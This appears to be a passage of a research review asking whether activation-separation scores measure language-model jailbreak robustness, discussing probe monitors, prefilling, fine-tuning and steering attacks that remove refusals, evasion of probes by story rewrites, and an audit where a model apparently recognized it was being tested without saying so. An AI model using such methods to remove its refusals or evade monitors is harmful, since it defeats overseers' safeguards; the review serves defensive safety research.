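Two classifiers with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier that scores 94% of harmful prompts above every harmless one, and the remaining 6% below every harmless one, has an AUROC of 0.94 and catches 94% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A classifier that scores every harmful prompt above exactly 94% of the harmless ones also has an AUROC of 0.94, but at that false-alarm rate it catches none of the harmful prompts.

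The same problem can appear when a model changes after researchers have fitted a probe. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base version of Gemma-3-1B and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, only slightly below the 0.979 of a direction fitted to the tuned model. But it had lost most of its practical value, catching only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for the new direction.

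The percentages are uncertain because the evaluation included only 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit depended on the seven or eight that scored highest. A third of the harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose alarming wording makes false alarms more likely than in normal traffic. None of the prompts was an adaptive attack, so even the 99.6% for WildGuard measures detection of ordinary harmful requests, and an attacker might evade detection much more often.

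### Probes in production

Despite these problems, probes have the great advantage of needing almost no extra compute, because they only read activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well overall as a separate Gemini model that read each prompt, with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute. The findings informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini.

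Long prompts were the hardest technical problem. A simple linear probe averages its scores over every token, so if someone hides a 200-token request in 900,000 tokens of code, the request contributes only about 0.02% of the average. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution but can cause far too many false alarms, as it did in Doda's experiments. One of the Gemini probes of this kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

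The researchers chose a compromise for their main experiments. Their selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It flagged only 1.2% of long harmless prompts, even though its training data contained no long ones. The rates at which it and two alternatives missed attacks were as follows:

| Attack prompts | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
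|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in long contexts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe outperformed the linear one, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts was only 0.7%. Combining it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain, produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

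However, the better design hardly helped against attacks rewritten as stories. In the final version of this test, which Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming", Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, and an automated judge checked that the resulting answers were still harmful. Because the rewriting was not adjusted to the probe, this was not an adaptive attack as defined earlier. A more complicated version that revised its attacks using feedback was not significantly better. An attacker trained against the probe, like those Nasr and colleagues used on other defenses, might well evade it more than 42.5% of the time. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

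The selected probe's overall error rate obscures this weakness. It was 2.6% because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting is sensible for a product with a huge number of legitimate users, but it makes the error rate a poor measure of how the probe would perform against an attacker.

A probe can also read the activations after the model has begun to answer. This might help against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) originally reported that a probe on the first few generated tokens stopped all 40 prefilling attacks on each of seven models, though the attacks came from a single family of templates. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave this and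 the paper's other experimental results unsupported, so this approach can't yet count as a success.

Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. A defense that intervenes only when a representation at one layer looks different enough from harmless ones will miss any attack whose representation looks harmless at that layer. This is true almost by definition, however widely separated the ordinary harmful and harmless prompts are. Only an attack on the defense can show how easily an attacker can write a prompt that produces such a representation.

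Anthropic has developed another way to read activations that doesn't require examples labeled harmful or harmless. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the vector. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested without saying so. Plausible descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked their audit findings with other methods.

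Tools that read a model's activations are becoming more important because its written reasoning may reveal less of what it is doing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

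## Experiments that measure separation and attack outcomes together

Most of the studies described so far measured separation on one set of prompts and attack success on another, or compared models that differed in several ways at once. A more direct test measures both on the same model, ideally on the same prompts. If separation protects a model, attacks should succeed less often when the model clearly places them among harmful prompts, and a model that has lost its refusals should also have lost its separation.

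The evidence for the first prediction is mixed, and the second was wrong in all six models tested. A model can clearly separate harmful and harmless prompts and still answer the harmful ones, because recognizing harm and refusing are different steps in its computation. Separation at the first token of an answer is also a weak predictor of what the model does later in that answer.

### Harm scores and successful attacks

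In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts. They prepared a plain version of each request and a version disguised by one of five jailbreak templates, such as a role-play. The harmful and benign requests received the same templates, so a detector couldn't tell them apart just by recognizing a template. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the prompts, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the answers were harmful.

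They also gave each prompt a harmfulness score before the model answered. They inserted three artificial vectors at a fixed place in the system prompt and measured how strongly the model attended to them from the end of the prompt. A classifier trained on 2,000 other prompts converted these measurements into a score from 0 to 1. They kept the place fixed because a template might otherwise change where they measured as well as the text they were measuring. The model wrote its answers without the vectors.

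| | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against benign requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The score detected harmful requests well, but successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. Pairing every successful disguised harmful request with every failed one gives 1,971 pairs, and the failed attack had the higher score in about 78% of them.

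This reversal makes sense if a model tends to refuse requests that it recognizes as harmful, because the attacks that succeed will then mostly be those it recognizes less clearly. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that clear recognition protects a model on a given prompt. But the overall AUROC of 0.803 doesn't show how many attacks the model fails to recognize clearly.

The reversal makes the score a poor filter for successful attacks. Luo and colleagues chose a cutoff intended to flag 5% of benign prompts, and it flagged 5.7% in practice. It blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). The share of harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from 27% before filtering to 35% among those that passed, because the filter mostly removed requests the model would have refused anyway.

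This filter would still be better than none. It reduced successful attacks from 27 to 23, and stopped about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have at the same false-alarm rate. With a cutoff that flagged 11.1% of benign prompts, 19 attacks succeeded. The reversed ranking explains only about a quarter of the successful attacks that passed the stricter cutoff. The filter would have missed about half of them even if they had not been disguised.

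The model's activations did contain information that predicted which attacks succeeded. The researchers used the same internal measurements to train a classifier on attack outcomes instead of harmfulness. Its AUROC was 0.930 on requests left out of training and 0.875 when they left out a whole family of templates. If this classifier had blocked as many harmful requests as the 5% filter, about 4 successful attacks would have passed instead of 23. This comparison doesn't match the two filters on false alarms for benign prompts, so the practical advantage may be smaller.

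On a set of 350 more natural jailbreak prompts, a classifier trained on attack outcomes had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for one that used only the prompts' words. Training such a classifier requires successful attacks, so the classifier can't replace attacking the model. It may also fail on new kinds of attack, as Kirch and colleagues' probes often did.

### How far the reversal extends

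There were only 27 successes, but the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.220 runs from 0.109 to 0.343, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A more serious concern is that 21 of the successes came from just two of the five templates, so the reversal could partly reflect differences between templates. Comparing attacks within each template weakened the reversal, raising the AUROC to 0.333, still reliably below 0.5. With only the two most successful templates, the AUROC was 0.313 and its confidence interval just reached 0.5.

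The reversal survived several other changes to the experiment:

- Sampling five new answers to each request gave AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how the researchers defined success.
- Four other internal scores, including one that needed no inserted vectors, gave 0.145 to 0.248.
- A second automated judge counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27, and the AUROC was again 0.220.

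No human reviewers checked the judges' labels, and the two judges disagreed about 13 of the 100 disguised requests. The true number of successful attacks is therefore uncertain, though the ranking hardly depends on it.

The pattern varied across models. Using each model's own scores, the AUROC for success was 0.078 for Qwen2.5-7B, where only 10 attacks succeeded, and 0.470 for Mistral-7B, which is close to guessing. Luo and colleagues also tried seven published attack methods on Llama. They analyzed 23 combinations of score, model, attack and judge. Successes ranked reliably below failures in 12 of them and reliably above in none. But the combinations share the same 200 requests, and the researchers estimate the 23 amount to only about 2.5 independent results.

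Comparing the models' separation with their behavior gives stronger evidence against using separation to measure robustness. On ordinary prompts, the AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.957 and 0.982 in all five models measured. Yet on the same 100 disguised requests, Qwen gave harmful answers 10% of the time, Llama 27% and Mistral 70%. Mistral also gave harmful answers to 68% of the plain requests, even though its internal measurements distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones about as well as the other models' did.

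The researchers also found a case in which the measured separation came from how the prompts were encoded rather than whether they were harmful. When they put only the harmful prompts into a simple encoding, such as a shifted alphabet, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded the benign prompts too, it fell to 0.50 to 0.52.

### Separation that survives the loss of refusal

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed models' refusals and checked whether the separation disappeared too. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models from four families on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. This cut the models' refusal rates on AdvBench from at least 91% to at most 6%, and Llama Guard rated 84% to 98% of the fine-tuned models' answers unsafe.

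To measure separation, the researchers trained a linear probe on each original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. They repeated this at four layers and for three training runs per model. The AUROC for distinguishing harmful from benign prompts ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Much of the separation therefore remained after the models stopped refusing.

As in the earlier probing studies, most of this separation did not come from safety training. New probes on three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained versions on the same prompts. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) likewise finds that base models already encode harmfulness. In the instruction-tuned versions, the feed-forward layers push toward refusal more strongly, and more selectively for harmful prompts.

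Part of the separation also comes from vocabulary. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.834 to 0.846, even though the researchers took the harmful and benign prompts from a single dataset to make the comparison harder.

The probes were trained and tested on the same prompts, although in different versions of the model. When Lee and colleagues used separate prompts for Llama, the probes' AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a word-frequency baseline. This weakens the claim that the damaged model kept a rich understanding of harm, but the probe results still contrast with its near-total loss of refusals.

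Despite the high AUROCs, a monitor using the probe's original cutoff would have failed in most of the tests. Its accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and benign prompts together, which can put nearly all of them on the same side of the cutoff without changing their order, so the AUROC can stay high. Choosing a new cutoff from benign prompts helped in many cases but made some worse.

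This attacker changes the model's weights, which is possible when the weights are public or a service lets customers fine-tune the model, but not for an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot. The experiment shows that changing the weights can remove almost all refusals while leaving separation intact, so a high AUROC on its own isn't evidence that a model refuses harmful requests. It doesn't show that a prompt could have the same effect.

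Lee and colleagues then asked whether knowing where refusal breaks down would help a defender. They replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original model's, for the prompt and every word of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, doing this at early layers restored few refusals, but doing it at layer 15 brought refusals back to between 77% and 91%. An obvious defense is to freeze the layers up to that depth so that fine-tuning can't alter them.

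The researchers froze the first 18 layers and let the attacker train the rest. With 100 harmful examples, the model still refused no more than 1% of requests, and the layer where original activations could restore refusals moved up to 27 or 28. Freezing helped when there were only five harmful examples, keeping refusals at 91% or more, but it failed with 25. It might therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop an attacker who chooses how many to include.

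### Recognizing harm and refusing

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, describe how the method works. It starts from the same difference r that the simplest probes use, the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. The researchers compute r at many layers and token positions and keep the version with the strongest effect on refusal. Adding r to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests. To make it answer harmful ones, they replace each activation x with

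x′ = x − (u · x)u,

where u is r scaled to a length of 1. This removes the part of x that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

The method doesn't distinguish recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages for the two kinds of prompts can reflect either step or both. Separating the two steps requires cases in which they conflict.

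*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) adapts a test from Zhao and colleagues (2025), whom it credits with showing that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The researchers add a question to each request so that the model should reply by accepting if the request is harmful and refusing if it is harmless. If changing part of the network alters these replies, that part probably helps the model judge harm rather than only producing refusals.

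*HARC* (2026) computes one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers. It proposes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is still present, and trains models to couple the two directions as a defense.

In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. But skipping one later layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and two automated evaluators confirmed each one. Though six cases are too few to show how common such failures are, they show that changing a later layer can reverse the outcome after the model has encoded that a prompt is harmful.

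*Knowing without Acting* (2026) tests whether a very strong recognition signal can force a refusal. The researchers disabled the attention heads they had identified as responsible for refusing, then added the recognition direction at up to 20 times its normal strength. Refusals did not increase. This result was likely with those heads disabled, but it suggests that the recognition signal had no other effective route to refusal.

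Successful attacks can form a distinct group. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studies models that accept both images and text. In their middle and later layers, a linear classifier could distinguish benign inputs, refused harmful inputs and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly. The models gave harmful answers to the jailbreaks despite this clear separation, and the attacks did not work by making harmful inputs resemble benign ones in these layers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also finds clear clusters of jailbreak and benign prompts and uses them for detection, but it explicitly does not treat high separability at a layer as evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak.

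Recognition still matters for ordinary requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varies harmfulness and alarming vocabulary independently:

| Request | Refusals, Qwen | Refusals, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 66% |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 59% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 12% |

Removing the alarming words barely changed how often either model refused harmful requests. The words mattered more for harmless requests, since Qwen refused only 8% of those without them. Whether these models refuse a plain request depends mainly on whether it is harmful. An attacker can weaken a model's recognition of harm or break the link between that recognition and refusal. A score that compares harmful with harmless prompts measures only the recognition.

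### Clean directions as targets

An attacker who can edit a model's activations can suppress refusals without a clever prompt, by computing the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and using it to change the activations. This kind of attack is called steering. If one direction captures the distinction cleanly, it may be easy to find, and changing the activations along it may be enough to suppress refusals. Teo and colleagues argue that larger models represent abstract concepts more cleanly, which makes them more capable but also more vulnerable to steering. They call this the paradox of linear separability.

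The evidence that larger models have cleaner directions comes from prompts about positive and negative emotions, because the smallest models in the comparison had no safety-trained versions. Probes were noticeably more accurate in models whose representations had more than 2,000 dimensions. This supports a general link between model size and linear structure, but it doesn't directly show that the link holds for safety.

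They also give a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions, and assuming normally distributed representations, the complexity is at most roughly

L√(D/N),

where D is the number of dimensions, N the number of examples and L a limit on the size of the weights. Halving D lowers this limit by about 29%. Teo and colleagues infer that an effective steering direction should be harder to find in fewer dimensions. The formula is only an upper limit on what linear functions can fit, so it doesn't prove that compressing a particular model will protect it.

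To test the idea, they built two defenses that compress representations. One applies a random projection inside an attention head, and the other squeezes the output of the model's first layer through a narrower bottleneck. In both cases they then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests. The steering attack had these effects on refusals of 100 harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, random projection | Attack, bottleneck |
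|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 3% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 92% | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen2-7B | 99% | 11% | 89% | 23% |

Fine-tuning explains some of the improvement. The training used for the random projection raised Llama's refusals under attack from 3% to 66% even without the projection, but left Gemma at 37% and Qwen at 14%. The compression evidently added protection in most cases. It also made safe and harmful prompts less linearly separable, so less separation went with more resistance to this attack.

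The protection made the models less useful. With the random projection, Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 24% to 2%, and Qwen's from 82% to 28%. With the bottleneck, Llama kept most of its accuracy, scoring 21%, but Qwen did not. Under attack, the bottleneck version of Llama also refused 30% of harmless requests.

Two further results limit the case against clean separation. An attack that searches for adversarial prompts without editing activations succeeded on 42% of requests to the original Llama, 53% with the random projection and 43% with the bottleneck, so reducing separation didn't help against an attacker limited to text. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model separated safe and harmful prompts less clearly, but this didn't protect it from steering, which reduced its refusals to 1%.

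The paradox describes a real vulnerability in models whose internals an attacker can edit, but it doesn't show that better separation makes a model weaker in general. An attacker with that much access could usually fine-tune the model instead, as Lee and colleagues did, without looking for a clean direction.

### Safety beyond the first token

The Safety Alignment Margin uses logits from the first token of an answer, which is where safety training tends to have its strongest effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took written harmful answers and, at each position k, computed the KL divergence

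D(aligned(next token | prompt, first k − 1 tokens) ‖ base(next token | prompt, first k − 1 tokens)),

which measures how differently the two models predict the next token. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models predicted its continuation much as the base models did.

Much of the models' apparent safety came from the first few words of their refusals. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. Starting its answers with a short refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings likely.

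Prefilling attacks exploit this by supplying the start of the model's answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50%. Some services let users prefill answers, and anyone running an open model can do so. A first-token separation score would not reflect this weakness, because the attacker replaces the token it measures.

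Fine-tuning attacks also affected the opening tokens most. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the weakness arises because ordinary safety data almost never includes answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Adding such examples to the training data often made the models more robust to common attacks.

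Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested newer models with much longer harmful openings. After 25 tokens of a harmful opening, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in the open models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Training Gemma-2-9B to refuse partway through an answer helped, but it refused only 58% of the time after 500 tokens.

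The models' internal representations nevertheless indicated that the answer was harmful. Chat models use a marker to show where the assistant's turn begins, and safety training teaches them to make the decision to refuse or comply right after this marker. The researchers inserted the marker again in the middle of an answer and recorded the model's representation there. A linear probe on these representations distinguished harmful from benign conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out data.

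Separation depended heavily on where it was measured. In a two-dimensional plot of one Llama layer, harmful and benign conversations overlapped just after the user's prompt. They became clearly separate at markers inserted later, but not at the latest ordinary token of the answer. Probes on the full representations also worked consistently better at the marker. A separation score from the start of an answer therefore can't replace one measured later, or even one measured at a different token nearby.

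Zhang and colleagues used the signal to build two defenses. In the simpler defense, the system inserts the marker into a temporary copy of the answer at regular intervals and lets the model continue for up to 20 tokens. If the continuation is a refusal, the system stops the original answer. In the second, a probe reads the representation at the marker and stops the answer if it detects harm, so the model doesn't need to generate a continuation.

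When 500 tokens of a harmful answer to an AdvBench request were already written, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in 0.4% of cases. Inserting the marker and then letting the model continue raised the refusal rate to 91%, and the probe stopped every harmful answer. The probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers to XSTest's harmless prompts. It also reduced the success rate of four published prompt attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%.

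These results strongly support using separation as part of a defense, but they don't show that separation measures the model's own robustness. Gemma almost never refused on its own, even though a simple probe could detect harm from its representations. The protection came from a system that produced those representations at the right place and acted on them. The difference is even clearer in a DeepSeek reasoning model, where inserting the marker often failed to cause a refusal but the probe still stopped nearly all harmful answers.

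The signal also survived fine-tuning fairly well. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless data, the probe still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's harmful answers that began with 100 supplied tokens. After training on harmful data, it stopped about 90%. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that separation outlasts refusal. Here the original cutoff also remained useful, perhaps because the separation at the marker was wider to begin with.

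An operator needs access to the model's activations to use the probe, and a few harmful words may reach the user before the probe stops an answer. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the probe. The prompt attacks that Zhang and colleagues used were not designed to evade it, so the 2% success rate doesn't show how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

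## What would make a separation score a valid measure of robustness

A separation score would be a valid measure of robustness if it predicted how hard a model is to break, including for models and attacks that weren't used to develop the score. None of the language-model studies described so far tested this. Such a test would require many models that differ in separation but not in safety data, and an adaptive attack on each one. Social scientists have methods for measuring things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, and these methods help identify which evidence is missing.

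### From a score to a decision

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, a property nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. Confusing the two can do harm, as when some US health systems used patients' expected care costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients one model selected. More accurate cost figures would not have fixed this, because the mistake was treating cost as need.

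Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. A silhouette score could therefore be good evidence that a model's switch between conditioned behaviors works but poor evidence that the model resists attack.

In a framework developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, the case for using a score is a chain of inferences. For the Safety Alignment Margin, the chain would be:

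1. Scoring: the logits and labels of 3,000 answers give a margin of 0.131.
2. Generalization: another sample of similar prompts would give about the same margin.
3. Extrapolation: models with larger margins are harder to attack.
4. Decision: a model with a margin above some cutoff is safe enough to release.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to this framework, advises collecting evidence for each inference and concentrating on the most questionable assumptions. For the margin, the weakest inference is extrapolation, but running more S-Eval prompts would support only generalization.

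Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction for scores that detect harmful prompts. They say a score has construct validity if it ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, outcome validity if it ranks successful attacks above failed ones, and decision validity if a cutoff keeps working on new prompts. Their own score had construct validity but ranked successful attacks below failed ones.

The detector's cutoff also held up less well than its ranking of prompts. AUROC, which measures the ranking, fell from 0.985 on familiar prompts to 0.850 on a set of jailbreaks. F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged, fell from 0.925 to 0.559 at the original cutoff. A release rule with a fixed separation cutoff could fail in the same way, even if separation ranked models correctly.

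Messick describes two general threats to validity, and both apply to the Safety Alignment Margin. A test can be too narrow, as the margin is when it leaves out everything after an answer's first token. A test can also measure irrelevant differences, such as whether an answer opens with "To" or "I".

Researchers can check for these problems by comparing a score with other measurements. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) identifies two core criteria in the original formulation of construct validity. Measurements of the same construct should agree, and they should be distinguishable from measurements of other constructs. A separation score should therefore correlate more strongly with the results of adaptive attacks than with, for example, differences in writing style.

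Agreement with another measurement is weak evidence that a separation score is valid if the other measurement is also flawed. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, two scores for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime may agree because both count arrests, even though arrests miss many crimes and include innocent people. Two separation scores computed from the same prompts could likewise agree because of flaws in those prompts, even if neither score measures robustness.

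Research on language models often gives weak evidence that its tests are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Many of the tests also used questions chosen for convenience, with 12.3% taking all their questions from readily available datasets and another 27.0% taking some.

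### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers would have to validate a separation score against attack results, which can themselves be misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately.

One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established one. But it used the most promising of 392 answers to each request for the new attack, and only a single answer for the established one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%.

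Repeating a request can rival a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times, using a setting that makes its answers more random. They got at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, though that figure comes from a different judge.

Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful, which also inflates the success rates. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

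Judges introduce errors that can differ between models. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against both model A and model B. The judge flags 76% of A's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for B. It is right 80% of the time on each model, but the measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. If people check a sample of answers from each model, researchers can correct for this:

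true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The formula gives 50% for both models.

Real judges can disagree much more than this. When Luo and colleagues ran best-of-N attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard 3 labeled 94% as successful and Qwen3-14B labeled 26%. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats language-model judges as measuring instruments whose reliability and validity need evidence.

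Rankings can also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The one that made small random changes to the text succeeded less often than the other on a single attempt, but more often when the attacker had 15 attempts. A separation score that looks valid for one number of attempts could therefore look useless for another.

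### What sampling can establish

Suppose a model handles 1,000 independently sampled harmful prompts without failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, so the model could still fail on as many as 3,000 of a million similar prompts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

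The calculation assumes the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 50 requests reworded 20 times each, and all the versions of a request succeeded or failed together, the upper limit would be about 6%. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the sample, so it doesn't limit an attacker's success rate.

Researchers can learn more from a sample of prompts by estimating how likely each one is to cause a failure, even if it hasn't caused one yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. They took logarithms of the probabilities twice, fit a line to the ten highest, and extended it to larger samples.

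For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as a power of ten, the probability has an exponent that shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that the exponent will keep shrinking by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should cause a failure about 1.7% of the time.

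Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they forecast the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. But they assumed that the attacker does not adapt and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

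*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to estimate each prompt's probability of failure with fewer samples. The researchers alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and give less weight to answers the original model would rarely produce. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

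Testing each request once missed most of the risk in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 plain requests when asked once. Over 10,000 tries per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The risk also depended on wording. Llama had an estimated 0.00001% chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of which was written as an attack.

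Feng and colleagues forecast the results of larger attack budgets instead. If an attack succeeds on a share S of requests within n attempts, they estimate its success within N attempts as

1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α,

where α describes how quickly the remaining requests give way. If 60% of requests succumb within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Using 100 attempts to forecast 1,000, they had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted values apply only to the same attack, model, judge and set of requests. The formula also treats every attempt on a request as equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from failures.

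Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages. If 10% of prompts produce long answers, 10% of those produce very long ones, and 10% of those produce extremely long ones, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long answer. Their method needs no access to a model's internals. They have used it to study runaway length and repetition but not harmful answers, and they warn that the estimate depends on how they generate the prompts. They also note that red teaming finds failures without estimating how probable they are.

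### A study that could test the score

Before attacking any model, researchers could check a score's reliability by computing it on two separate sets of prompts. If a model's score differed as much between the two sets as scores differed between models, the score would be too unreliable to use.

One way to test a separation score is to compare safety-trained models with copies whose refusals have been disabled. Any measure of robustness should drop sharply for those copies. The AUROC of a harmfulness probe fails this test, because Llorente-Saguer found that it changed by no more than 0.003.

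Scores that passed both checks would go on to a controlled experiment. Researchers would train 80 models, using five random seeds for each of four model families in each of these groups:

- ordinary safety training;
- the same training, with an added term in the loss that increases separation;
- the same training, with an added term that reduces separation;
- the same training, with an added term that separates prompts by something irrelevant, such as their topic.

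All 80 models would train on the same safety data for the same number of steps. The last group would be a placebo control, since any added term could affect robustness just by disturbing training.

The study needs many models because chance differences between training runs can be large. Suppose the attack success rates of similarly trained models have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 models in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points between two groups. With five in each group, the difference would have to be about 30 points. The researchers should also check whether the effect appears in all four families.

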